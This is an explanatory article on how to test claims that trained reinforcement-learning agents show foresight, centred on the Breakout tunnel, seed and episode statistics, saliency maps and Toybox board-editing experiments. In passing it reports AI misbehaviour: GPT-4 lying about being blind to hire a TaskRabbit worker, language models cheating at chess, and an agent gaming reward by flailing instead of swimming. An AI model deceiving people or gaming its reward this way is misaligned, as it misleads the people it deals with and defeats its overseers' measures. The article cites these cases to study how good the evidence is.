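# Testing claims that trained agents show foresight: behavioural controls and what they found

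## What a claim of foresight says and which explanations it must beat

In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break up a wall of bricks. A program built at Google DeepMind learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall. The ball then went through the tunnel and bounced around behind the wall, knocking out more bricks. What evidence would show that the program foresaw this?

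*From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015), DeepMind's public account of the work, counted the tunnel among the program's "surprisingly far-sighted strategies". This could mean only that the strategy brings its reward late, whatever the reason for following it, or that the player foresees the reward and acts to get it. The same ambiguity applies to claims about simulated hide-and-seek players that ride a box over a barricade, and about a Go program's move that no expert expected.

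### Agents, rewards and training

An agent is a program that observes an environment and chooses actions in it. In Breakout, the environment is the game, the observations are screen images and the actions move the paddle. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what it has observed to its next action. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the policy by trial and error. The agent receives a numerical reward, such as points for breaking a brick, and the training procedure adjusts the network so that the agent collects more reward. An episode is one game from start to finish.

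Training does not aim only at the next point. It aims at the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with later rewards counting for less. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, use the standard definition, which for a return from time *t* comes to

G_t = R_t + γR_{t+1} + γ²R_{t+2} + …

where R is the reward at each step and γ, a number no greater than one, sets the discount. With γ at 0.99, a point that arrives a hundred steps from now still counts for about 0.37 of a point today. So training can strengthen an action on account of what happens long afterwards, and it can do this whether or not the agent ever represents what happens afterwards.

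The network keeps changing during training, and the agent explores by trying actions of uncertain value. Researchers normally hold the network fixed during evaluation and observe how it performs. A claim of foresight is about the network as it is during evaluation, so its training history is only indirect evidence about whether the claim is true.

A model-based agent has a component that predicts what its actions will do, and typically runs a planning algorithm on those predictions. Engineers don't build such a component into a model-free agent or explicitly train the agent to predict how its actions will change the environment, though they may well train it to predict how much reward will follow. DeepMind's model-free Breakout program learned to estimate the return that would follow each available action, and mostly took the action with the highest estimate. The label "model-free" describes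 how engineers build and train an agent, but does not settle what a large network learns to compute. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports that one model-free agent plans internally when it plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

### Foresight and planning

An agent shows foresight when it internally represents a later consequence of an action and chooses the action because of that representation.

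Formal work on agency puts similar weight on dependence. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) analyses intention in terms of the outcomes that give an agent its reasons for choosing a policy. *Discovering Agents* (2022) characterises agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that blocks a flow of water may have a useful effect, but it is not an agent under this definition because it would sit in the same place if the effect were harmful. With trained networks, the adaptation can happen through further training or in the existing agent. If digging tunnels were no longer rewarded, another round of training would presumably produce an agent that dug fewer of them. The question that bears on foresight is whether the existing agent would stop digging without retraining.

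The Breakout program estimates future return and acts on the estimate, but this is not enough to show foresight. Dolan and Dayan (2013) explain why in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a review of the psychology and neuroscience of choice. A model-free learner compares its prediction at one step with the reward it then receives plus its prediction at the next step, and corrects the difference. Over many corrections it caches a number for how well things tend to go from each situation, but the number carries no information about which events will make things go well. Dolan and Dayan call this kind of control "fundamentally retrospective". If the outcome suddenly loses its value, the cached number stays the same until new experience lowers it, whereas an agent that represented the outcome itself could change its behaviour immediately.

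Planning is narrower than foresight. It means computing a sequence of future actions before taking them, and using that sequence to choose what to do. Search is planning that generates several candidate plans, evaluates them and picks one. An agent could have foresight without planning if, for example, it represented only that a gap in the wall leads to points, and aimed at gaps for that reason.

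Researchers disagree about how much of the mechanism the definition of planning should include. Guez and colleagues observe that many definitions require explicit look-ahead with a model, and ask how to classify a network that imitates such a planner almost perfectly. They chose to measure planning by behaviour. Bush and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. A claim of foresight requires the stricter definition because it is a claim about why the agent acted. Behaviour may still be the only evidence available, but it must then be used to infer how the agent chose its actions.

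### Three claims that are easy to run together

Someone who watches the tunnel clip and calls the agent far-sighted may be claiming any of the following:

- The behaviour has good later effects: digging the tunnel leads to more points.
- Training produced the behaviour because of those effects: tunnels led to points, so the procedure strengthened whatever led to tunnels.
- The agent now represents those effects and chooses by them: it digs in order to get the ball behind the wall.

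Only the last claim is about foresight. The claim about effects is the easiest to check, since the score is on the screen. The claim about training is plausible for any agent that RL has made good at a game, but it still needs evidence. An agent might send most balls to the left because they are easier for it to return from there, and the tunnel on the left would then be a by-product.

Training can select a behaviour for its distant effects without the agent foreseeing them. *What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) shows this by re-examining two well-known animal experiments. In one, by Mulcahy and Call, bonobos and orangutans chose among objects, one of which would work as a tool when they returned to a feeding apparatus an hour or more later. In the other, by Kabadayi and Osvath, ravens chose a stone or a bottle cap that they could exchange for food after a delay of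 up to 17 hours. Both pairs of researchers took the results as signs of flexible planning.

Lind simulated a learner that cannot imagine future states at all. It keeps two sorts of memory: *v*, the value of performing a behaviour B towards a stimulus S, and *w*, the value of the stimulus itself. When the behaviour leads to a new stimulus S′, both memories move towards the worth of what came next:

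Δv = α(u′ + w′ − v)
Δw = α(u′ + w′ − w)

Here u′ is the inborn worth of S′, w′ is its learned worth, and α is the learning rate. Lind set α to 0.2 and the worth of the good food to 6. Suppose all the learned worths start at zero, and ignore the small cost of acting. On the first trial the learner takes the tool, reaches the apparatus, uses the tool and gets the food. The learned worth of the apparatus rises to 1.2, while that of the tool stays at 0. On the second trial the tool leads to an apparatus that now has learned worth, so the tool's own learned worth rises to 0.24, and on the third trial to about 0.62. Learned worth spreads backwards from the food one step at a time. After enough practice the tool is worth nearly as much as the food, and the learner picks it over the distracting objects hours before the food is available.

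Across 500 simulated subjects, this learner reproduced the main patterns in both experiments, though it underestimated the ravens' success with the stone and did worst on an ape experiment in which the apes no longer had to use the tool. A simpler learner without *w* could not reproduce the results. The simulation does not prove that ravens lack foresight. But a learner with no representation of the later meal makes much the same choices, so the choices alone cannot establish that the ravens had one. The rule Lind used is also closely related to the rules that train model-free agents, so the same argument applies to Breakout with little adjustment.

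Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) make a similar demand of research on AI misbehaviour. In *Position*, they distinguish evidence that a behaviour occurs, evidence about its downstream effects, and evidence about why it occurs. Evidence about why it occurs must come from interventions and tests of alternative explanations, and without it they would treat talk of a system's intentions as unsupported. They don't think action must always wait for such evidence, since the fact that a behaviour occurs can be reason enough to monitor a system. That seems right, and it applies to foresight too. We can take precautions against an agent that behaves as if it looks ahead before we know whether it does.

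### The rival explanations

What else could produce a clip that looks like foresight? Five explanations come up repeatedly.

- A memorised action sequence: the agent replays a string of paddle movements that scored well in training, and would replay it with the bricks rearranged.
- A reactive habit: the agent responds to the present screen by a fixed rule that happens to pay. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019), in *Toybox*, watched trained Breakout agents hit the ball to predictable places whatever the arrangement of the bricks.
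- A shortcut cue, which predicts the right action in training but is not what makes it right. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recalls an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag on many of the horse pictures.
- A lucky find during exploration, later reinforced: a run of random movements opens a tunnel, points pour in, and training makes those movements more likely.
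- Selection of the clip by the observer: somebody watches hundreds of episodes and shows the one that looks planned.

Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, is the classic example of a shortcut. He tapped out answers to sums with his hoof and satisfied a commission of experts. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then arranged for the questioner not to know the answer, and Hans failed, because he had been reading the questioner's posture. More correct answers in the original setup would not have revealed this, since Hans could have produced them either by doing sums or by reading posture. Pfungst needed a test in which those two abilities would lead to different behaviour.

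The standard example of selection by the observer is the chimpanzee Washoe, who had learned 132 signs of American Sign Language and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) uses the ape-language research of that period as a warning to people who study scheming in AI systems. It argues that the ape researchers recorded the most impressive combinations without estimating how often such combinations would turn up by chance. "Water bird" may have been an invention, or it may have been one of a great many pairings, most of which nobody had reason to remember.

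These explanations can be true together, and the lucky find is compatible with foresight. An agent might stumble on the tunnel, learn from the points that followed, and end up with a representation of what tunnels do, much as people find things by accident and later do them on purpose. But because an agent can find the tunnel by luck, the discovery alone does not show that the agent worked the strategy out.

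### How much a single clip can show

The point about Clever Hans has a simple mathematical form. Let E be the evidence, F the hypothesis of foresight and R a rival. The likelihood ratio is

P(E | F) / P(E | R),

the probability of the evidence if foresight is the explanation, divided by its probability if the rival is. Multiplying the odds of F against R by this ratio gives the new odds. A clip can be very probable under foresight and still be worth next to nothing, if it is about as probable under the rival.

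The numbers in this example are invented. The clip shows a tunnel at the left end of the wall. An agent with foresight would produce this tunnel with probability 0.9, and an agent with a habit of hitting the ball to the left would produce it with probability 0.6, a ratio of 1.5. A viewer who started with a 20% chance of foresight, or odds of one to four, should raise that estimate to about 27%. Researchers then place a nearly finished tunnel at the right end, and the agent sends the ball there. If the probability of this is 0.8 under foresight and 0.1 under the habit, the ratio is 8, and this less spectacular observation raises the viewer's estimate much more, from 27% to 75%.

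The 75% holds only if foresight and the leftward habit are the only possible explanations. Each other explanation has its own ratio, and an experiment that nearly rules out the habit may do nothing to rule out a shortcut cue. Picking a clip from many episodes weakens the evidence further. If a lucky tunnel appears in 2% of episodes, someone who looks through 200 independent episodes has about a 98% chance of finding at least one. Such a clip would then be almost certain to exist under either hypothesis, so the ratio falls to roughly one.

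Some philosophers and statisticians, known as likelihoodists, would compare hypotheses only when the likelihoods are completely objective, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic*. For foresight in a neural network, nobody has objective likelihoods, only guesses, which is a good reason to distrust any precise figure calculated from them. It is also a reason to prefer experiments whose results would be much more likely under one hypothesis than the other, so that people with quite different guesses will still agree on which hypothesis the result supports.

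A hypothesis must also be specific enough for us to work out how likely the evidence would be if it were true. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed papers that explain agents with saliency maps, which are heat maps showing which parts of an input image most affect a network's output. They found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what the agent had learned, and three came with additional or more direct experimental evidence. Some could hardly have been tested, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating which features matter, what representation the agent has learned from them, and what behaviour results. In the tunnel example, the claim would be that the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel and therefore moves the paddle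 to hit the ball towards it. If so, the agent's aim should follow the tunnel when somebody moves it.

### Which control tests which rival

A control, in this setting, is an observation or comparison on which foresight and at least one rival disagree.

| Control | What researchers do | Rival it tests | What it can leave standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated counts | Record how often the behaviour occurs, over many episodes and several separately trained agents | Selection by the observer | Any explanation on which the behaviour is common |
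| Perturbation | Change the environment after training and see whether behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts | Reactive habit; shortcut cue; memorised sequence | A habit broad enough to cover the change |
| Held-out layouts | Test the agent on levels, maps or puzzles that it never met in training | Memorised sequence | Habits and cues that carry over to new layouts |
| Random baseline | Run random actions, or an untrained network, on the same task | Luck without learning | Everything that training can produce, foresight or not |
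| Novelty-seeking baseline | Reward an agent only for reaching unfamiliar states | Lucky find during exploration | A habit that the task's own reward shaped |
| Adversarial opponents | Train or choose opponents to find situations in which the agent fails | Shortcuts and habits that ordinary opponents never expose | Weaknesses that the opponents did not find |
| Planning tests | Allow extra computation before the agent acts; look for plans inside the network and alter them | Reactive habit, including cached values | Disagreement about what counts as planning |

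A failed control needs to be interpreted as carefully as a passed one. Suppose researchers move the tunnel and the agent keeps hitting the ball to the old place. The agent may lack foresight, or the altered screen may be so unlike anything in training that the network no longer detects a tunnel. Atrey and colleagues use "fat-hand", a term from the literature on causal modelling, for interventions that disturb more than the experimenter intended. Researchers can test for this problem by checking whether the agent still plays competently on the altered screen. If it returns the ball as well as before but ignores the tunnel, confusion becomes a much less convincing explanation.

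## From one clip to a rate: counting across episodes and training runs

An unedited clip of the Breakout tunnel proves that one trained agent dug a tunnel in one episode, which is enough to refute the claim that such agents can't do it. The clip doesn't show how often the agent tunnels, how many separately trained copies would do the same, or under what conditions.

People often leave out the conditions under which an episode happened when they retell it. Summerfield and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, a language model that reportedly tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, and pretended to be blind. People often don't mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. The episode still shows that the model could produce the lie, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model would do unprompted.

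Watching clips is a good way to find out what to count, because they can reveal behaviour that scores don't show. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, describe a simulated swimming task in which an agent can collect a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing. The learning curve looks like progress, and only a video shows that the agent isn't swimming.

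### How searching produces a clip

Suppose a behaviour happens by accident with probability *p* in each episode, independently of the other episodes. The chance of at least one instance in *n* episodes is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the accident happens once in 1,000 episodes, the probability that it happens at least once in 5,000 episodes is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3%. On average there will be five clips to choose from.

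Viewers rarely decide beforehand which behaviour would impress them, so an impressive clip can take far fewer than 5,000 episodes to appear. If twenty different accidents would each have looked clever, and each happens independently once in 1,000 episodes, then 250 episodes give the same 99.3% chance of seeing at least one of them as 5,000 episodes give for a single accident.

Choosing among agents has a similar effect. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, point out that researchers often train several agents, score each on some episodes and keep the one with the best score. Each score is partly luck, so the best score is usually higher than that agent's true average. This gap grows with the number of agents and shrinks with the number of test episodes. Retesting the chosen agent on new episodes removes the bias. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses a language model to write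 new RL algorithms, retested its winning programs this way, and they scored slightly lower than before on seven of nine tasks.

The same remedy works for clips. Researchers can use a clip to decide what to look for, then set it aside and count how often the behaviour occurs in new episodes.

### Two separate counts

Researchers can run one trained agent for many episodes to measure how reliably it behaves in some way. They can also train many agents from different seeds to measure how reliably the training procedure produces agents that behave that way.

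Clary and colleagues measured how scores varied across both episodes and training runs. They trained agents with three algorithms on five Atari games, using ten seeds for each combination, and recorded 100 games from every agent. With one algorithm, scores in Q\*bert fell into two clusters even for individual agents, and the overall mean was one of the agents' least common scores. In Space Invaders, two clusters appeared when the researchers pooled the agents' scores. In Breakout, one set of agents had a mean score of 209.3 with a standard error of 3.2, but their individual scores covered nearly the whole range possible on the first level.

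A success rate measured over many episodes can be reliable for one agent but misleading about how well the training works. *RE-0* (2026) trains agents that control robots by writing code. On a task called "spill", one trained agent succeeded in all 50 test episodes. Two more training runs, identical except for the seed, produced agents that succeeded in 33 episodes each, compared with 34 for the model that all three started from.

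Some algebra shows why extra episodes can't fix this. Suppose researchers train *k* agents and run each for *m* episodes. Let μ be the average rate of the behaviour across all the agents that the procedure could produce, and τ the standard deviation of the rate between agents. The variance of the estimate of μ is

τ²/k + (μ(1 − μ) − τ²)/(km).

Running more episodes per agent shrinks only the second term. If μ is 0.5 and τ is 0.3, a thousand episodes from one agent give a standard error of about 30 percentage points, while a hundred episodes split evenly across ten agents give about 10 points.

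*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) found the same pattern in practice when it compared agents with and without memory on small grid-world tasks. It needed 43 seeds to detect a five-point difference in success. Evaluating each agent three more times reduced this only to 36, because most of the variation came from real differences between seeds. Researchers still have a strong reason to favour episodes, because they take little compute. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a study of language models, gives the cost of retraining as the reason most of its results come from a single model.

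### What three out of three supports

Suppose that researchers train three agents and all three show the behaviour. If a share *p* of all possible training runs would show it, the chance of this result is p³. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of *p* at which the chance falls to 5%:

p³ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.37.

A procedure that produces the behaviour in well under half of its runs can still produce it in three runs out of three. The hide-and-seek work also used three seeds.

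If a behaviour never occurs in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is the value of *p* that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When *n* is large, this is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If nobody sees a tunnel in 300 episodes, the agent's rate could still be about 1%. The rule is too crude for a handful of seeds. For three seeds, it gives an upper bound of 100%, whereas the exact figure is 63%.

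| Training runs | Lower bound if all show the behaviour | Upper bound if none do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 3 | 37% | 63% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 20 | 86% | 14% |
| 50 | 94% | 6% |
| 100 | 97% | 3% |

These are exact one-sided bounds. Papers more often report two-sided intervals, which put half of the 5% at each end. For three out of three, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) method gives a lower limit of 29%, while the Wilson interval, a popular approximation, gives 44%. The two methods differ little when there are more seeds. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trained 50 agents of each type and reports Wilson intervals of 92.9% to 100% where all 50 showed a behaviour and 0% to 7.1% where none did. The exact method gives almost identical figures.

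All of these bounds assume that nobody chose which runs to report. Henderson and colleagues list influential papers that reported only their top two, three or five runs. Suppose that 30% of runs show a behaviour, and that a laboratory trains ten agents and reports the best three. About 62% of the time, at least three of the ten agents will show the behaviour, and readers will see three out of three.

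### How much trained copies differ

Agents trained with identical settings can perform very differently, so a small sample of training runs can mislead. Henderson and colleagues used a standard algorithm called TRPO to train ten agents on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. They divided the agents into two groups of five and averaged each group's learning curves. The two averages looked like the results of different algorithms, and a significance test gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. One split of ten runs is weak evidence, but larger studies have since found the same problem. A follow-up, *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), recommended that researchers use power analysis to calculate how many runs they need to detect a difference of a given size.

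In a much larger experiment, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games, with only two to three hours of play per game. They then repeatedly drew smaller sets of runs from the 100 to see what a laboratory with fewer runs might have reported. The median scores varied so much that one algorithm may have been better than another that had beaten it in the published results. Reliable medians on this benchmark needed about 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 commonly thought to be enough. Most earlier papers on the benchmark had used three or five.

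Averages can also hide a split between agents that learn a task and agents that don't. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained two algorithms with 100 seeds on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of the runs with the PPO algorithm failed, and a band of one standard deviation around the mean did not include them. A confidence interval for the mean is worse at showing such a split, because it narrows as researchers add runs, however much the agents differ.

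RLDISCOVER ran into this problem on MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. A run either solves the task or fails completely. An early test with three seeds happened to include two failures, but with ten seeds the same program succeeded eight times. A few runs can also agree by chance. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe RL, three runs on each of two tasks gave similar results and therefore a narrow interval, which the next 17 runs contradicted.

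These studies mostly concern average scores, while a claim about a clever behaviour usually concerns the share of agents that show it. Estimating a share takes more seeds, because each run contributes only a yes or a no. *Memory or a Clock?* needed 11 seeds to detect a ten-point difference in average success, but 93 to detect the same difference in the share of seeds that learned the task, and 369 to detect a five-point difference in that share. However, an exact interval for a share is valid even with three seeds, though it is very wide. *Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Jordan, White and colleagues, 2024) found that a common type of interval for average performance could be unreliable with fewer than about 100.

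Have researchers responded by training more copies? Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023), in *AdaStop*, counted runs in the papers at a leading conference in 2022. Of 18 papers that used a popular set of simulated robots, 11 had three to five runs and only three had more than ten. Recent papers vary widely:

- *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), on language-model agents, used one seed for each of its original main results and two for some additional ones.
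- *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) used three trained agents, with 30 evaluations each.
- *CIG* (2026), on exploration, used five seeds.
- *CRAX* used ten in its main results, after a check with 20.
- *Temporal-Causal Inference* used 50, on tasks small enough to make this affordable.

These few papers can't establish an average, but they show that single-seed results still appear. Cost is a large part of the reason. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL for language models, calculates that establishing a two-point improvement would take about 99 seeds per method, given the variation in its own runs, and adds that almost nobody runs that many.

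Claims about striking behaviour often need far fewer than a hundred seeds. If nine out of ten trained agents tunnel and none of ten comparison agents do, ten seeds per group are enough to show the difference.

### Scoring a clever behaviour

Breakout reports the score, but researchers have to define a tunnel themselves. They should write the definition down before they start counting, and it should describe events and leave out motives, because "the agent deliberately tunnels" would assume what is in dispute. They might count a tunnel when the ball gets above the top row through a gap no more than two bricks wide while at least half of the wall is still standing.

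Definitions can also be too broad. Summerfield and colleagues criticise a study of language models that cheat at chess for its definition of a "hack". The study counted an unexpected move as a hack because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but a bad move would also meet this definition.

*StructRL* (2026) shows how researchers can prove that they fixed their rules in advance. Before each block of runs, the team wrote a file listing the tasks, seeds, measures and decision rule, and stored its checksum, a string of characters that would no longer match if anyone edited the file. A run counted as a stable success only if the agent succeeded at two consecutive checkpoints. The team disclosed that it had amended one file after the first ten runs had started but before it evaluated any results.

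An automatic detector can apply the definition to every episode if it can read the state of the game. People should check a sample of its decisions, because when a behaviour is rare, even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than true detections. If an agent tunnels in 0.1% of episodes, and the detector catches every tunnel but also wrongly flags 1% of the other episodes, about ten out of every eleven flagged episodes will be false alarms.

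Some behaviours are too varied for a detector, so people have to judge them. The raters should not know which agent they are watching or which result the researchers hope for, and at least two should score each episode independently. The percentage of episodes on which raters agree is a poor check when the behaviour is rare. If two raters each say "yes" to 3% of episodes, they will agree on about 94% of episodes even if they choose at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring the raters' agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the maximum possible. In this example, raters who agreed 95% of the time would have a kappa of only about 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement.

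The count also needs a denominator. An agent that loses the ball early can't finish a tunnel, so it's worth reporting the rate both among all episodes and among those that lasted long enough. The episodes must also differ. If the game and the policy are both deterministic, a hundred episodes from the same start will be identical. Atari researchers often prevent this by making the game repeat the agent's previous action at random, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* does so with a probability of 0.25 at each step.

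Researchers need a rule for when an agent counts as showing the behaviour, such as tunnelling in most of its test episodes. They can then report the rate for every agent, the number of agents that met the rule, and a confidence interval for the proportion that meet it. If seven agents out of ten meet it, the exact two-sided 95% interval runs from about 35% to 93%.

### When a rare behaviour matters

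A rare behaviour can still be real and important. A single well-documented instance shows that the behaviour is possible, however low its rate. A low rate doesn't make it harmless either, since something that happens once in 1,000 episodes will happen about 1,000 times in a million. Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can reveal worst cases, but they compare an isolated instance to a tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out. We can't tell whether the player is cheating or made a mistake unless we know whether they do it repeatedly.

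A low rate undermines claims about what is typical. If two agents out of fifty tunnel, it's wrong to say that this kind of training teaches agents to tunnel. Similarly, tunnelling isn't an agent's usual strategy if it happens in 1% of its episodes, even if a highlight video shows only those episodes.

A behaviour can be rare across training runs or across episodes, and the difference matters for claims of foresight. If one agent out of fifty tunnels in nearly all its episodes, training seldom produces tunnellers, but this agent has a stable policy, and researchers can test whether foresight explains it. If all fifty agents tunnel occasionally, accident is a much more plausible explanation. Even then, the behaviour may be rare only because the opportunity is rare. For example, a Go program can't repeat a brilliant move until the same position comes up again, but researchers can restore the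 position and record how often the program chooses the move.

A high rate removes the suspicion that somebody picked a lucky episode, but an agent without foresight could also reach a high rate by habitually hitting the ball to the left.

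## The Breakout tunnel, tested by editing the board

Researchers have to move the tunnel to tell whether an agent aims at tunnels or habitually hits the ball to the left. A group based mainly at the University of Massachusetts Amherst did this in 2018 and 2019, after rebuilding Breakout so that they could edit it.

### From a tunnel to a "tunneling mode"

The original claim is about the deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2015. Kumaran and Hassabis, who co-wrote that paper, said in a post that DQN "learned to first dig a tunnel at one end of the brick wall" so that the ball could bounce around the back. The words "first" and "so" suggest foresight because they present the tunnel as a means to something later. The post supports this description with a video and gives scores over 30 evaluation episodes, but the scores don't show how often the agent tunnelled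 or whether it could have tunnelled anywhere else.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, examined a different agent, which they had trained with an algorithm called A3C. Its network has two outputs. The actor gives a probability for each action, and the critic estimates the return to come. To make a saliency map, they blurred a small patch of the screen and measured how far each output moved. For the critic, the saliency of a patch is

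S = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

where V(I) is the critic's estimate from the frames so far and V(I′) is its estimate when the patch in the latest frame is blurry. The actor's saliency uses the same formula on the raw scores behind its action probabilities.

They expected possible tunnel sites to be salient from early in the game, but reported that the agent switched into and out of a "tunneling mode" from one frame to the next. In their example, the critic was fairly inactive at first, had begun responding to the far left of the wall 20 frames later, and kept doing so for the next 70 frames. They based this conclusion on what stood out to them in saliency videos of three episodes, each 2,000 frames long.

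The critic responded to the tunnel, but the actor chooses the moves, and its saliency had settled on the ball and the paddle. A critic that has cached a high value for screens with a gap at the left would produce the same map without foresight. The actor and critic share most of their network, so information about the tunnel may well reach the actor, but the critic's map can't establish that it does.

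Greydanus and colleagues tested saliency maps on agents trained to imitate an expert. The training screens had extra pixels, which revealed the expert's move to some agents and were meaningless for the others. The two groups played similarly, but the maps showed which agents were using the hint. Saliency maps can therefore identify pixels that affect an agent's output, but a "tunneling mode" is an interpretation of why those pixels affect it.

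Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, drew a bolder conclusion from another kind of heat map. Over six training runs, they compared the relevance of the ball, paddle and tunnel with that of the average pixel. The network first concentrated on the ball, then also on the paddle, and finally on the corners, where it had learned to dig. They thought this clearly indicated "the unfolding of strategic behavior". They did not test this claim by editing the input, as they did in a better experiment on an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures weakened the classification, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari made the classifier label the car a horse.

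### A game that experimenters can edit

Researchers usually train and test Atari agents in the Arcade Learning Environment, an emulator that runs the original games. It supplies a picture of the screen or the console's memory as 1,024 bits, but does not label which bits represent which brick. An experimenter could paint a brick out of the picture, but the brick would still be in the game, and the ball would bounce off what looked like empty space. To remove the brick from the game, the experimenter would have to work out how the game stores its wall. This was possible, but the work involved was enough to leave the tunnel claim untested.

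Tosch and colleagues got round it by writing their own versions of Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders, called Toybox. An experimenter can pause a game, export its complete state as text, change a brick or the direction of the ball, and resume play. To check that the copies were faithful, they trained 30 agents on the original and 30 on the copy of each game, using three algorithms with ten seeds each, and ran every agent for 30 games. Scores were similar in the two versions, and the algorithms ranked in roughly the same order.

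The two versions are similarly difficult, but agents trained on one version of Breakout can't necessarily play the other. Tosch (2020), in *System Design for Digital Experimentation and Explanation Generation*, reports that agents trained on the emulator's Breakout could not score in Toybox's, or the reverse, even though the two screens look almost identical to a person. The same swap worked for the other two games. Researchers who want to move the tunnel in Toybox would therefore have to train a new DQN there instead of loading the 2015 program.

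### One brick left in the column

The tunnel test works as follows:

1. Start a game with one life and a full wall of 108 bricks, in six rows of 18.
2. Remove every brick in one column, then put one of them back.
3. Let the trained agent play until it loses the ball, clears the level or uses up four minutes of game time.
4. Record how many steps pass before that one brick disappears.
5. Do this 30 times, take the median, and move on to the next brick.

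Each board is one hit away from an open tunnel. An agent that aims at tunnels should therefore hit the remaining brick quickly in any column, or at least do about as well on the left as on the right.

The agent that Tosch and colleagues tested, which had trained with the PPO algorithm for 50 million steps, did neither. It cleared one column in the centre very quickly, and the column to the left of that and some bricks at the upper left more slowly. Everything else took about equally long. Median times ranged from 17 to 400 steps. The researchers saw the habit of hitting the ball to predictable places when they watched the games.

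In an earlier and fuller account, a 2018 workshop paper on Toybox, Tosch and colleagues compared this agent with one trained for only 10 million steps. The less trained agent also favoured one place, but on the right side of the screen. The researchers rejected the hypothesis that the agents could exploit a tunnel anywhere, and concluded that each was good at making only one specific tunnel.

The agents' general competence makes it less likely that the edited boards simply confused them. The longer-trained agent averaged 777 out of a possible 864 points on ordinary boards. When the researchers launched the ball at 72 different angles, both agents coped with most of them, probably including some they had never met in training. The exceptions were horizontal launches, where the ball bounced from side to side forever, and near-vertical launches, where the better agent sometimes kept hitting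 the ball from the exact centre of the paddle without making progress.

Most of the test boards also aren't natural tunnels. A player digs from below, so the top brick is normally the last one left. Only 18 of the 108 boards have this form. The other 90 have gaps above a brick that still blocks the way, which seldom happens in an otherwise whole wall. A fairer summary would separate the 18 natural boards from the rest. But the central column was fast and most other columns were slow, so the unnatural boards can't be the whole explanation.

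An agent that foresaw the benefit of a tunnel but could place the ball accurately only in the centre would sensibly ignore a nearly finished tunnel at the edge and dig its own, so poor aim may partly explain the result. In a related test, Tosch and colleagues removed every brick but one. The longer-trained agent cleared many more of these lone bricks quickly than the other agent, but there was no obvious spatial pattern, and the slowest bricks still took a median of about 400 steps. They suspected that aim improves unevenly across the screen. They also suggested that the agents might have memorised action sequences, or learned only to keep the ball in play. A quick hit doesn't prove good aim either, because the ball travels freely on a nearly empty board and can hit the brick by accident.

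### Moving the tunnel under a saliency map

Atrey and colleagues used Toybox to test whether saliency follows a tunnel when the tunnel moves. Their survey of saliency claims lists the "tunneling mode" as untested. Of the three claims with further experimental evidence, two came from one paper, in which researchers edited the game and found that their agents repeated their behaviour from training.

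To explain what makes a good edit, Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention:

- A distortion changes the pixels but not the state of the game. Blurring a patch to make a saliency map is an example, and it can produce a picture that the game itself would never draw.
- A semantics-preserving intervention changes the pixels and the state of the game, but leaves intact the concept under study. Reflecting a symmetrical game from left to right moves the tunnel but keeps it a tunnel.
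- A "fat-hand" intervention is meant to change one thing but also alters the concept under study. Their example is teleporting the player to a new position.

Whether sliding the bricks sideways is a fat-hand intervention depends on the agent's concept of a tunnel. The slide preserves the tunnel but changes its distance from the ball and paddle, so it is fat-hand if the agent's concept is "a tunnel that I can reach from here". Atrey and colleagues dealt with this by sliding the bricks various distances, mirroring the bricks alone, and mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together.

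Saliency did not follow the tunnel. It weakened when the bricks moved left, strengthened when they moved right, and still did not match the original when the whole scene was mirrored. Neither the tunnel's presence nor its position relative to the ball and paddle accounted for the original bright patch, so something about the location mattered. This undermines the inference from a bright patch at the tunnel to an agent that has learned to aim at tunnels.

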